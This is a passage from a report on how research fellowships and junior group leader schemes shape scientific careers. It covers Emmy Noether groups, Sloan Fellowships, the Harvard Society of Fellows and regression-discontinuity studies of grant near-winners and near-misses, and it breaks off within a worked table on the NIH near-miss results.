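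Böhmer, who worked on the first full evaluation of the programme, asked whether leading a junior group qualifies people for senior posts (Böhmer 2007). In a later discussion of the same research, Böhmer argued that early independence from professors brings new challenges and potential conflicts as well as career benefits. Young group leaders who don't work under a professor lack one to defend them when the department allocates rooms and students.

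Like the ERC study, the career studies of these group leaders don't report what became of the students and postdocs in their groups.

### How many are left stranded?

Few Emmy Noether holders got a professorship in their first three years. About 45% had one by the end of the award, which then usually lasted five years. Roughly a third of the rest became professors within the next two or three years.

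The other 37% of holders were not professors in 2015, but more than nine in ten of them were still independent researchers. Heidler's categories don't record whether researchers at that level had permanent contracts, and many probably didn't. Those who weren't professors were about 41 on average, around the usual age for a first professorship in Germany, so they were not yet unusually late. More than eight in ten of the earliest Emmy Noether holders had become professors by 2015.

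The critics are right that many group leaders run out of funding without a permanent post. But for most of them, this seems to have meant several more years of insecurity rather than the end of a research career. The outlook was worse for the minority who waited longest. In the DFG's later data, 27% of holders had no professor title 11 to 15 years after the decision, and 16% had no recent contact with the DFG. Some of the 16% had gone abroad, and others had presumably left research.

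The American award holders had more employers to choose from. Of the 25 who answered the survey, 16 had accepted a tenure-track offer from a new institution and 11 had accepted one from the institution that hosted their award. At least two people must have done both, so between 64% and 100% of respondents had found a tenure-track post. If none of the 14 who didn't answer got such a post, the share among all 39 would be at least 41%.

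Holders of the Early Independence Award faced a less obvious problem when their funding ran out. The NIH gives R01 applicants an advantage if they have never held a major NIH grant, but it counts this award as one, so holders have to compete with established scientists while still very junior. Five holders named this as an unintended consequence of winning, more than named any other. The rule is still in force. Another funder could accidentally do similar harm if its award makes people count as too senior for the next grant before they have a record to match.

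### Adding a tenure-track option

One way to reduce the risk is to give people longer. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, offers eight-year University Research Fellowships to scientists who usually have three to eight years of research experience after the PhD. The fellowship covers salary and research costs, which can include staff, at a university or research institute in the UK or Ireland. A fellow has time to finish a slow project and still look for a job, but may also reach their forties before finding out that no university will offer them a permanent one.

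A host can instead offer a tenure-track option, agreeing at the start to review the group leader for a permanent post. The Max Planck Society and the Technical University of Munich have done this together for some research groups, whose leaders also become tenure-track professors at the university. The leader knows who will make the decision and when, and the university can watch them run a group for several years before making a permanent commitment.

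The K99 releases its independent funding only to researchers who have found a job. Nobody can use up that money and then be left without a job, but the minority who get no post never run a group with the award. An Emmy Noether leader runs a group first and looks for a job later, with several years of leadership experience.

None of the evaluations compares similar group leaders with and without a tenure-track option, so the size of the option's effect is unknown. It would almost certainly make the years after the award more secure for those who get it, but it would also change who is selected. A university that has to commit to a possible permanent post needs a vacancy in the right field, and may prefer someone whose topic fits the department's plans. This rules out some people a fixed-term scheme could back, particularly in a new field that no department has yet decided to hire in.

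An option to stay at the original host is also worth less to people who would leave anyway. Since their award, 64% of the Early Independence Award holders had taken a tenure-track post at a new institution, so many found their long-term post away from the host that gave them their first laboratory. Only 13% of the R01 group had made such a move since their grant, but many of them already had a faculty job and less reason to move, so the difference doesn't show that the award caused the offers. If a host can't promise a permanent job, letting the leader take the money elsewhere may be the most useful protection it can offer.

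## Sloan Research Fellowships: recognition with little money

Junior group leader posts give researchers a team before they have a permanent job. Sloan Research Fellowships go to people who already have a tenure-track post, and they pay too little to support much of a team. This makes them a good case for studying what recognition can do without much money.

### How the award works

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, has awarded the fellowships since 1955, at first only in physics, chemistry and mathematics. They now also cover computer science, economics, neuroscience and Earth system science, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Sloan Research Fellowships*. Each fellow gets $75,000 over two years and can spend it on staff, equipment, travel, summer salary or anything else that helps their research. The university can't take any of it for overheads. Vanderbilt University's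 *Limited submission opportunity 2027 Sloan Research Fellowships* (2026) lists the same sum for the next round. The award was $40,000 in 2001, roughly $75,000 in today's money.

Candidates must work at a university or college in the United States or Canada, have regular teaching duties and not yet have tenure. They need a nomination from their department head or another senior researcher, and a department can nominate up to three people in each field. The application consists mainly of a CV, two papers, three letters of support and a one-page statement. Because the statement is so short, the selection committees must judge candidates mostly on past work, whereas reviewers of K99 applications at the National Cancer Institute relied heavily on the research plan. In 2026, the foundation chose 126 fellows from more than 1,000 nominees, or about one in eight (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

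Only people who are already PIs can win a Sloan Fellowship, so it can't turn a postdoc into one. At most it helps a new PI keep the job, recruit people or take risks. The money is a tenth of the maximum for the K99's independent phase. It might pay a doctoral student for a year or two, or cover a pilot experiment that a grant panel would reject. It may go further in mathematics and economics, where research is cheap and many professors' salaries cover only nine months of the year.

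The foundation spends about $9.5 million a year on the awards, enough for only 13 of those independent phases at the maximum rate. So the fellowship could be good value even if it makes only a small difference to each fellow.

### Counting Nobel Prizes

Supporters of the fellowship usually point to the prizes fellows later won. By February 2026, fellows had won 59 Nobel Prizes, 72 National Medals of Science and 17 Fields Medals, the highest honour in mathematics (University of California, 2026). The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Sloan Research Fellows Announced* (2025) adds that every winner since 2009 of the John Bates Clark Medal, a leading prize for younger economists, had been a fellow.

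The Nobel count is large partly because the scheme is old. The Sloan Foundation's *Fellows Database* gives a total of more than 5,000 fellows since 1955, so at most about 1.2% have won a Nobel Prize. The Daily Princetonian's *Three professors win Sloan fellowships* (2001) put the number of Nobel winners among fellows at 26. That number has since more than doubled, but it would have grown even if the foundation had stopped awarding fellowships in 2001, because scientists often wait decades for the prize.

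For the same reason, the share of fellows who eventually win a Nobel Prize will be higher than 1.2%. Many fellows also work in fields without their own Nobel Prize. The Sloan Foundation's *2026 Fellows* (2026) lists 126 fellows, 51 of them in mathematics, computer science or Earth system science.

The Sloan Foundation (2021) named Richard Feynman and John Nash among its past fellows, but both had done their prize-winning work before the fellowship existed. Feynman did his Nobel-winning physics in the late 1940s, and Nash published his equilibrium concept in 1950.

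That 1.2% should be compared with the figure for nominees who narrowly missed out, not for untenured professors in general. MIT, Harvard and Stanford employ 22 of the 2026 fellows, and young professors there have better prospects than most.

An invented example shows how much selection alone could explain. Suppose 1,000 nominees in one year include three future Nobel laureates, and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. On average, 1.5 future laureates will be among the 126 fellows (1.2%) and 1.5 among the 874 unsuccessful nominees (0.17%). Fellows would be about seven times as likely to win a Nobel Prize even if the fellowship did nothing for them.

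The Clark Medal record is better evidence that the committees choose well, since only nine of the 2026 fellows are economists. But the medal also goes to young economists working in the United States, so the two committees may be recognising the same people. Other awards overlap in the same way. Harvard Society of Fellows' *Three former Junior Fellows awarded Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowships* (2026) lists three new Sloan Fellows who had already held the Society's selective fellowship. If one of them wins a Nobel Prize, it will count in the records of both schemes.

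There seems to be no matched or quasi-experimental study of Sloan Fellows, although one may exist. The foundation could probably commission one cheaply. If its committees rank the nominees, an evaluator could use regression discontinuity.

Studies of other career awards don't fill the gap. For example, *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) cites a Danish study in which winners of research council grants were twice as likely as rejected applicants to become full professors. Those grants came with research money, and the stronger applicants presumably won them.

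### Does recognition change how people see old work?

The best evidence on status alone comes from an award for more established scientists. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012) studied 424 researchers whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. These investigators get large budgets, which may improve their later papers, but money can't improve a paper that is already in print. So if an old paper starts to gain more citations than an equally good one by someone else, the author's new status is a likely reason.

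Azoulay and colleagues therefore paired papers that investigators had published before their appointment with papers by winners of early-career prizes. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had gathered citations at nearly the same rate up to the appointment. The investigator and the prize winner also held the same place in their papers' author lists. Such close matches are hard to find, and the researchers found them for 3,636 of 7,469 papers.

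Papers that were at least two years old at the appointment showed little or no gain in citations. Papers from the year before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, while their matched papers had an average total of 68. The yearly gain was largest at first and then gradually shrank.

Azoulay and colleagues call this effect relatively small. An extra 35% is a lot for a single paper, but only 549 of the 3,636 pairs were that recent. The average gain across all the pairs was about four citations per paper.

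Among the recent papers, the gain in citations per year (shown in the table) depended on how easy the work was to judge and how well known the scientist already was.

| Feature of the paper or scientist | Easier to judge or better known | Harder to judge or less known |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the journal | 1.3 (higher) | 2.6 (lower) |
| Novelty of the topic | 0.8 (lower) | 2.3 (higher) |
| Use of work from other fields | 0.9 (less) | 3.5 (more) |
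| Scientist's earlier citations | 0.3 (more) | 2.9 (fewer) |
| Scientist's age | 1.6 (older) | 5.2 (younger) |

We would expect this if readers use an author's status as a guide when they can't easily tell how good a paper is.

Selection may still explain some of the extra citations. The recent papers had at most a year of citations, so Azoulay and colleagues had little to match them on. If the institute's committee could see that a new paper was important, that paper would probably have overtaken its match anyway. The committee would also have relied more on recent papers when judging young scientists, who had fewer old ones. Azoulay and colleagues checked that the extra citations didn't come from elite scientists, the group the committee came from, but this doesn't rule out that the committee was good at spotting papers about to be widely cited.

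### What mathematicians did after the Fields Medal

Recognition can also change what winners do. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early work was also highly cited. The Fields Medal goes to mathematicians under about 40 and comes with only $15,000, so any effect comes mostly from its prestige.

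Medallists and contenders both published three to four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. The medallists also took on slightly fewer students, although this difference was only marginally significant, and their students published less.

About half of the fall in output came from trying new subjects. Before the medal, about 5% of each group's papers were far from the fields they were known for. The share later rose to 25% for medallists and 10% for contenders. Borjas and Doran estimate that the medal led to 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields, and that each took about 0.2 years longer to produce. The extra time comes to 0.12 years per year (0.6 × 0.2), or 12% of a medallist's working time.

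This may have been a good use of time. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology, then turned to oscillators such as pendulums and helped develop the mathematics of chaos theory.

Some contenders got into the study by winning the Abel or Wolf Prize, which often come late in a career. Selecting them partly for later success could make the medallists' decline look worse, but Borjas and Doran found a similar result when they left out everyone who had won either prize.

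Borjas and Doran also cite a 2013 study by Chan and colleagues that found the opposite for the Clark Medal, whose winners became more productive. Borjas and Doran suspect that a committee of economists can often tell who is about to do well, while a mathematics committee can't know whether an unfinished proof will work. If so, the Clark result is at least partly a selection effect.

### What the name could do for a new PI

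An award might matter more to someone who isn't yet well known, because it can change other people's opinion of them more. Suppose 30% of exceptional young professors win a Sloan Fellowship, but only 3% of others do. A dean who can't judge a candidate's research thinks there is a 20% chance that the candidate is exceptional. Out of 1,000 such candidates, 60 of the 200 exceptional ones would win, and so would 24 of the other 800. Learning of the award should therefore raise the dean's estimate from 20% to 60 ÷ 84, or 71%. If the dean had started at 90%, the award would raise it only to 99%.

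This works only if the dean doesn't already have the information behind the award. The candidate's closest colleagues have probably read the papers, and one of them may have written the nomination, so they should learn less from the award. A prospective student or a university in another city could learn more from it, because they can read the CV but haven't seen the confidential letters or heard the committee's discussion.

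The Howard Hughes results could understate the effect of a Sloan Fellowship. Sloan Fellows are usually less established than new Howard Hughes investigators, and the comparison scientists in that study had also won early-career prizes, including awards similar to a Sloan Fellowship. Azoulay and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a further honour on people who were already prominent, and a first honour may have a larger effect.

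There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect from a Sloan Fellowship, which is less exclusive and easier to overlook. The institute appointed only about 22 investigators a year during the study period, and investigators add its name to their affiliation on every paper.

Citations are also a poor guide to whether an award helps someone lead a group. A scientist who cites a paper has usually looked at it, while a student choosing a supervisor may have little to go on except reputation. Azoulay and colleagues looked only at papers published before the award, to exclude the effects of the students, equipment and money that status can attract. They acknowledge that the full benefit of status could be much larger than they measured, and these resources probably matter most to a new PI.

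The Fields Medal is a limited guide to how Sloan Fellows will behave. Medallists have already won the highest honour in their field and can publish less with little risk to their careers. Most Sloan Fellows face a tenure review within a few years and could lose their jobs if their output fell by a similar amount. A small, well-known award is unlikely to make them feel free to change subject before that review, though it might encourage a side project.

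Even if the Sloan name helps fellows recruit, other new PIs may recruit fewer students as a result. A student who joins a fellow's group because of the award would usually have joined another group without it, and a university that hires a fellow has one fewer post for someone else. So recognition could improve fellows' careers considerably without increasing the number of research leads.

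## Junior fellow societies: years of freedom with no set task

A junior fellowship gives a young researcher a salary and several years in which nobody tells them what to work on, whereas a Sloan Research Fellowship adds a well-known name and a little money to a job the holder already has. Junior fellowships usually come with no staff, little or no research money and no claim on a permanent post. The best-known version is the Harvard Society of Fellows, which opened in 1933 and copied an older custom at Cambridge.

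### What the founders had against the doctorate

Abbott Lawrence Lowell, Harvard's president from 1909 to 1933, thought that doctoral training held back the most original students. *Society of Fellows*, an article by Demos in Harvard's student newspaper, reports his complaint that American graduate schools had become "a mass production of mediocrity". Lowell wanted to keep the doctorate but add a second route into university teaching for a few exceptional people, who would be free of courses and examinations.

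In 1926 Lowell asked four colleagues to study fellowships in Europe. They looked at All Souls College in Oxford, the Fondation Thiers in Paris and, above all, Trinity College in Cambridge. One of the four, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, had won a Trinity fellowship. He thought such fellowships worked because fellows had an income and no set tasks, and because they spent a lot of time with people in other fields. The committee wanted any Harvard scheme to offer all of this.

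A large foundation twice turned down Lowell's requests for money. He then paid for the Society himself, with about $1 million, according to de los Reyes's *Fellows Promote Genius*. The first fellows got free room and board and $1,250 a year for three years, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. The plan allowed for at most 24 fellows, all men.

If exceptional people can direct their own work, as the founders reasoned, many of them would presumably have done well without a fellowship, so it is unclear how much one could add. The Society would help them only if the usual doctoral training would have done them real harm. Two of its most famous early members, the philosopher W. V. Quine and the psychologist B. F. Skinner, had finished their doctorates before the Society opened, so their careers aren't evidence of what a scholar gains by skipping a doctorate.

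The Society later gave up on replacing the doctorate. It dropped its age limit of 28, and by 1994 most junior fellows had a PhD or were finishing one. According to a call for nominations reposted by the Mary Jaharis Center (2020), fellows typically get the degree just before they start. The Society is now a postdoctoral fellowship with unusual terms. It still gives fellows free time and company, but its objection to the doctorate no longer explains what it does for them.

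### The terms today

Harvard chooses its junior fellows from nominees in any subject. Someone who knows the candidate's work, usually a supervisor, has to nominate them, and three other people must write letters. The candidate adds a proposal of one or two pages and three samples of work, and the senior fellows, who are mostly Harvard professors, interview a shortlist. In 1994 they received more than 200 applications, interviewed about 40 people and chose eight. By 2020 they usually chose 12 a year, with at most 36 fellows at a time.

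The Harvard Society of Fellows' *Nomination Procedure* lists a stipend of $101,000 for first-year fellows in 2025–26. Fellows don't have to publish or write reports, and they aren't allowed to teach. They must live in the Cambridge area, work full-time in the space Harvard gives them, and attend a Monday dinner and two lunches each week. The senior fellows join the dinner but traditionally stay away from the lunches so that the junior fellows can talk more freely.

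Colleges at Cambridge and Oxford still elect junior research fellows. Trinity College, Cambridge, offers people taking their first substantial academic post up to four years to research a topic of their choice "with no further duties". St John's College, Cambridge, typically receives around 900 eligible applications for its four-year fellowships, so even nine places would mean a success rate of only 1%.

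Later American societies kept the free choice of topic but added some obligations. The Michigan Society of Fellows' *The Fellowship* describes six awards a year, with one extra for artists in the next two rounds. Each fellow is also an assistant professor in a department, though not on the tenure track. People can apply without a nomination, but the society's *Application Guidelines* exclude anyone who earned their final degree at Michigan in the field they are applying in. This stops fellows from staying on with their supervisors.

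The Simons Foundation, a private funder of science and mathematics, started its Society of Fellows in New York in 2014. The foundation announced the latest group in *Simons Society of Fellows Welcomes Two Senior Fellows, 14 Junior Fellows* (2026). The fellows are scientists and mathematicians who work at different universities and research centres in the city and meet at the foundation. The foundation's *Junior Fellows of the Simons Society of Fellows* reports that fewer than 10% of nominees are selected.

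| Scheme | Length | Yearly pay | What fellows must do besides research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 3 years | $101,000 | Three shared meals a week |
| Trinity, Cambridge | Up to 4 years | £46,928, including housing | No further duties |
| Michigan | 3 years | $63,000 | Two terms of teaching, monthly colloquia, a yearly report |
| Simons | Up to 3 years | $102,799 (2027–28) | Weekly lectures and dinners, a yearly conference and a retreat |

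The three American societies pay their fellows but provide little or no money for research, and none gives an allowance large enough to hire an assistant. Harvard provides no research budget, although fellows in some fields can apply to a university fund for up to $50,000. Michigan fellows can draw up to $3,000 a year for research and travel, and Simons fellows get an allowance of $10,000.

A fellow's freedom therefore depends on the field. A philosopher or mathematician can start on a new subject the day they arrive, but an experimental biologist needs a bench, equipment and materials, which usually belong to a professor. Trinity College tells experimental scientists to arrange a place in a university laboratory. Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist who was a junior fellow at Harvard in 1994, told de los Reyes that for scientists the fellowship was much like a postdoc anywhere else, apart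 from the chance to get to know the other fellows. An experimentalist in someone else's laboratory may be free to choose only questions that the laboratory can help answer.

### What the famous names show

People usually argue for the Harvard Society by listing its members. Edward Tenner, a former junior fellow, gave a long list in a 1998 essay for Harvard Magazine. It includes Quine, Skinner, the linguist Noam Chomsky, the biologist E. O. Wilson and Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

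Even the length of such lists depends on who counts as a member. In 1994 de los Reyes credited the Society with 14 Nobel laureates. Tenner counted eight among the former junior fellows, one of whom had won twice, and five more who won while senior fellows. That makes 14 prizes, so the earlier figure probably includes senior fellows, the professors who chose the junior fellows. Their prizes aren't evidence that the Society turns people into research leads.

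A list also leaves out fellows with ordinary careers and candidates who were turned down after an interview but became famous anyway, and a comparison needs both groups. Tenner admitted that by the usual academic measures "it cannot be proved that the society has made a difference". He also pointed out that the Society looks for people who are good at directing their own work. The fellowship is supposed to develop that same quality, so the selection effect is especially hard to remove.

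The closest thing to systematic data in these accounts comes from 1996, when the economist Henry Rosovsky, another former fellow, read out the names of 81 former junior fellows who had held tenured posts at Harvard. The Society had elected more than 150 people by 1957. If it elected eight a year after that, roughly one in six of its fellows had held tenure at Harvard by 1996, and some of the rest were still too young to have it.

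This share is high, but Harvard professors had picked these people and then dined with them every week for three years. Fellows may have got Harvard jobs because the Society made them better scholars, because it had chosen the best young scholars available, or because the people who hired them already knew them. Andrew Gleason, the mathematician who chaired the Society in 1994, called it a very important recruiting ground for the faculty. Contacts with their selection committee may have helped the Markey Scholars in the same way.

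Fellows became leaders outside universities less often than the founders had hoped. Lawrence Henderson, the biochemist who first chaired the Society, expected some of them to run governments and companies. By 1998, Tenner could find no governor, member of Congress or president of a national research university among them, and only one major industrialist, the physicist Ivan Getting, who helped found the defence company Raytheon. This is weak evidence against the fellowship, since any group of a few hundred young scholars would contain few such people. Some fellows did lead large research organisations. The astrophysicist Larry Smarr, for example, directed a national supercomputing centre.

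Memoirs are more useful for showing how free time might change someone's work. The economist Amartya Sen said that he had the chance to take up other interests only when he was a prize fellow at Trinity. He turned to philosophy and later held posts in both economics and philosophy. Kuhn, who had trained as a physicist, wrote in the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that moving to a new field would have been much harder without his three years in the Society, and that he might not have managed it.

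But people write such accounts when the change worked out. De los Reyes mentions another Harvard fellow who used his freedom to take up chess and reportedly went on to play in national tournaments. A funder that asks for no reports has to accept some outcomes like this, and nobody seems to have measured how common they are.

The Society could learn more from its own records by comparing fellows with the finalists it turned down. If it interviewed 40 people a year and chose eight, thirty years of records would cover 240 fellows and 960 unsuccessful finalists. If 50% of fellows and 40% of the other finalists became PIs, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Selection would still explain part of any gap, but finding no gap would suggest that the free years had done little to help fellows become PIs.

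### What long-term freedom did for established scientists

The best evidence that freedom affects research comes from scientists later in their careers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants.

The institute funds people rather than projects. It appoints investigators for renewable terms of several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure if the long-term record is good. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and pay for work described in advance. A scientist may struggle to renew a grant if the project fails, and so has good reason to propose a safe one.

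The study compared 73 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 other scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. Azoulay and his co-authors used difference-in-differences, and used propensity scores to give more weight to the scientists who most resembled the investigators before the appointment.

The appointment raised an investigator's total number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number in the top 1% by citations by an estimated 96%. Investigators also published 35% more "flops", which the study defines as papers that were cited less than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages.

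Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as a sign that investigators took bigger risks. The figures only partly support this, because investigators published more papers of every kind. Suppose a scientist would otherwise have published 100 papers, including two in the top 1% and 20 flops. The estimates imply that the same scientist would publish 139 as an investigator, including about four in the top 1% and 27 flops. The share of top papers rises from 2% to 2.8%, while the share of flops stays at about 20%.

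So investigators did not fail more often per paper. But their share of flops hardly changed, though it should have fallen if all their work had improved. That fits a wider spread of results, with more great successes and no fewer failures.

The investigators also changed what they studied. Azoulay and colleagues compared the standard subject keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointment. The investigators' later papers used newer keywords and overlapped less with their earlier work than the comparison group's did. This is better evidence of exploration than the citation counts, because the prestige of the appointment could have brought extra citations but wouldn't have changed the keywords.

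Selection remains a problem because the institute's reviewers may have preferred scientists who were already moving towards a promising new topic, and publication records might not show this in advance. The appointment also brought a large budget, so the study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. Still, it found large effects on several measures that point the same way, which is much stronger evidence than there is for the junior fellow societies.

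### Why the result may not apply to junior fellows

The same freedom exposes a junior fellow to much more risk than it did the Howard Hughes investigators, who already ran laboratories. The head of a laboratory with six people can ask one of them to test a risky idea while the other five continue with safer work, so if the idea fails, the group loses a sixth of its effort. A junior fellow who works alone on the same idea may lose the whole fellowship's work.

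Junior fellows also have less time than their terms suggest. The Harvard fellowship starts in July and lasts three years, but universities usually advertise faculty posts in the autumn before the job starts. Most fellows would therefore have to apply after little more than two years, and would need results by then. An early failure may hurt their job prospects even though the Society doesn't penalize it. A Howard Hughes investigator whose first idea fails may get another term if later work succeeds, but a junior fellow can't renew.

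The study suggests that the length of a fellowship matters as much as the lack of set tasks. Four years at Trinity with no duties may encourage more risk than three at Harvard because the fellow has more time to recover from a failed project, but nobody has tested this on junior fellows.

### Freedom first, or a team first?

A junior fellowship gives practice in setting an agenda but not in directing other people. Fellows supervise no staff, manage little or no budget and, at Harvard, may not teach. A fellow can finish three productive years without finding a project for a student or dealing with a colleague whose work is going badly.

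Critics of unstructured freedom can also argue that junior fellows need practice in managing people more than they need time to think. Holders of the NIH Early Independence Award recalled feeling much readier to shape a research programme than to manage staff, and junior fellows may be similar.

How much management experience fellows lose depends on what they would have done instead. Ordinary postdocs rarely manage anyone either, so a fellow who would otherwise have been one loses little. An Emmy Noether group leader of the same age might already have run a team for several years. Much of the humanities doesn't work in teams, and a historian who sets an agenda that others take up may never need to direct anyone.

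Defenders of the societies can reply that researchers need to find a new agenda before they lead a team, because having a team makes it harder to find one. A new group leader has to give each doctoral student a project that will probably work within a few years, and the easiest source of such projects is the leader's own postdoctoral work. Once three or four people depend on that work for their degrees and next jobs, it is hard to drop. A leader who gets a team too early may learn to manage people well but continue a former supervisor's research.

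Kuhn's and Sen's moves into new subjects fit this reply. The Howard Hughes study is evidence against the strictest version of this reply, since the scientists in it changed direction while running laboratories. But they had secure money and established reputations, so they could risk moving a whole group to a new topic. A first-time group leader on a five-year grant might not be able to.

Whether researchers should work alone before leading a team probably depends on whether one person can develop the idea. A theorist can spend three years working out a new approach and then recruit people to extend it. In an experimental field, the leader may need staff to find out whether the idea is any good, so years without a team could delay the agenda rather than help it form.

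A fellowship that puts freedom first also depends on someone else to provide a team later. Harvard's fellows can usually hope for a faculty post with a start-up package. Without a next step like this, a fellow could end up with an original agenda and nobody to help carry it out.

Tenner reported that a significant number of the people the Society chose turned the fellowship down for assistant professorships. An evaluator could compare them with those who accepted, to see which group set more distinctive research agendas and which trained more future PIs. The committee picked both groups, so its judgement would not explain a difference between them. The people who declined probably had the best job offers, so the comparison would slightly favour starting a faculty job early. If the fellows still did as well or better, that would be good evidence for giving people free years before they lead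 a team.

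## Do fellowships pick future leaders or make them?

Independence fellowships may pick people who would have become research leads anyway, or the money, time and freedom may turn people into leaders who otherwise wouldn't have got there. In either case, fellows should outperform rejected applicants on average. But applicants who just made the funding cutoff should pull ahead of those who just missed it only if fellowships make leaders. If fellowships only pick them, the two groups should go on to similar careers.

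Near-winners could also pull ahead through the Matthew effect alone, so the most useful studies look at their research as well as their careers.

### A growing gap between near-equals

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) awards a series of personal grants, including the Veni, worth €250,000, for recent PhDs and the Vidi, worth up to €800,000, for mid-career researchers. NWO funds applicants strictly in order of their scores, which suits regression discontinuity. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared Veni applicants who finished one or two places above the funding line with those one or two places below it.

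| Outcome | Near-misses | Near-winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Near-winners also won more money from the larger NWO grants and the ERC. They were about €40,000 ahead of near-misses after four years and about €180,000 ahead after eight, not counting the Veni grant itself. The eight-year gap is 40% of the gap between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked applicants, although near-winners and near-misses had finished only a few places apart. Neighbouring applicants on the same side of the funding line did not differ significantly, so ability is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups.

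The Veni grant seems to have changed winners' careers without changing their papers or citations, the output evaluators usually count. Higher-ranked applicants had more of both before and after the competition, but those just above the funding cutoff did not have markedly more than those just below it.

Part of the gap arose because near-misses were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. The table implies that about 44% of the near-winners who applied won one, compared with 25% of the near-misses who applied. If near-misses had applied as often as near-winners but kept their own success rate, 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing 5 of the 16 points. If both groups are instead given the near-winners' success rate, the difference in applications accounts for about 8 points. The difference in applications therefore explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which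 success rate is used.

Bol and colleagues suggest that near-misses applied less because of discouragement and a lack of resources. They found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain the difference.

The difference in success rates is harder to explain. Near-misses who applied again won much less often than earlier winners, even though people who reapply after a rejection are probably the more determined or promising ones. The earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, or it may have given winners the time and pilot data to write better proposals. Publication counts can't separate these explanations, because pilot data can strengthen a proposal long before anyone publishes it.

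British data show a similar pattern. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of Medical Research Council early-career awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists. The study weighted the two groups to match on traits such as age, earlier funding and publication record. Winners later brought in more research income, but had no significant lead in publications or citations.

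Women who won gained citations relative to women who lost, while men did not. Stavropoulou and Viney suggest that the mentoring and leadership schemes offered to women partly explain this. In interviews, women also praised the awards' protected time and maternity policies. However, the published citation estimates imply that the difference between women and men is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.08), so it could plausibly be due to chance.

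### Two grants for working abroad

The evidence on mobility grants is less encouraging. NWO's Rubicon grant pays for up to two years at a foreign institution, and researchers must apply within a year of their PhD. *Getting off to a flying start?* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022), by a team from the Dutch government's economic planning bureau and Leiden University, covers 2,292 applicants from 2005 to 2013, of whom NWO selected 697.

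People can apply for a Rubicon grant only once, so the strongest rejected applicants can't reappear among the winners, unlike in the cancer institute's K99 data. Using regression discontinuity, Non and colleagues found no significant effect of winning on whether applicants were still publishing five years later, how much they published, how often others cited them or how many new co-authors they gained.

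This result and the Veni result don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies mostly measured different things. Both measured publications and citations, and neither found an effect. Non and colleagues did not report on professorships or later grants in their main analysis. They do cite an earlier planning bureau study, by Gerritsen and colleagues (2013), among the studies that found grants help careers. That study covered the same grant programme as Bol and colleagues did.

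A Swiss mobility grant had clearer effects on research. It pays for up to three years abroad and requires at least a year of postdoctoral experience. *Money to move* (Baruffaldi, Marino and Visentin, 2020) applied regression discontinuity to 1,132 applicants. Winners published in journals with a higher average impact factor, and the share of new people among their co-authors was about 20 percentage points higher. They also cited their own earlier work less, though they stayed in the same field.

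The fall in self-citation is the most interesting result for independence because it suggests that winners moved on from their previous projects. It doesn't show whether they chose the new projects themselves, since a postdoc who joins a famous laboratory may move from one supervisor's agenda to another's.

Baruffaldi and colleagues found no significant effect on professorships, but this is weak evidence against an effect because the sample was small. A simple comparison would need about 350 people on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 28%, the size of the Veni effect. Because the Swiss applicants were spread across the whole ranking, far fewer than that were close to the line.

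### What rejection does to people

The gap between near-winners and near-misses can also come from what happens to the losers. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first NIH application. The grants averaged $1.3 million, and the applicants were further along in their careers than most fellowship applicants.

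Near-misses were more likely to leave the NIH system. A year after the decision, the share who would apply for or receive NIH grants in the future was 11.2 percentage points lower among near-misses than among narrow winners. The researchers estimate that a single near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the system over ten years by 12.6 points. Some of these people presumably continued their research with other money, but many must have stopped leading a biomedical group.

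Surprisingly, near-misses who stayed active published about as many papers per person as narrow winners, and their papers were more likely to be hits, which the study defines as the top 5% by citations for their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of near-misses' papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for narrow winners. Near-misses each received about $290,000 less NIH money over those years and did not make up the difference from other sources.

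Wang and colleagues call this "what doesn't kill me makes me stronger". They concluded that weaker scientists leaving explains at most part of the near-misses' advantage. They tested this by removing narrow winners from the data until the same share of each group remained. Near-misses still did better, even though the winners removed were those with the fewest hits and the most papers, which raised the remaining winners' hit rate as much as possible.

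The test is less strict than it sounds because it assumes that the winners who left on their own were no better than the near-misses who left. Suppose each group starts with 80 strong scientists, who have a hit rate of 16%, and 20 weaker ones, who have a hit rate of 4%, and everyone publishes the same number of papers. Ten winners leave for reasons unrelated to talent, so eight are strong and two are weaker. Among the near-misses, only the 20 weaker scientists leave.

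| Who remains | Strong | Weaker | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses | 80 | 0 | 16.0% |
| Winners, before the deletion | 72 | 18 | 13.6% |
| Winners, after deleting ten weaker ones | 72 | 8 | 14.8% |

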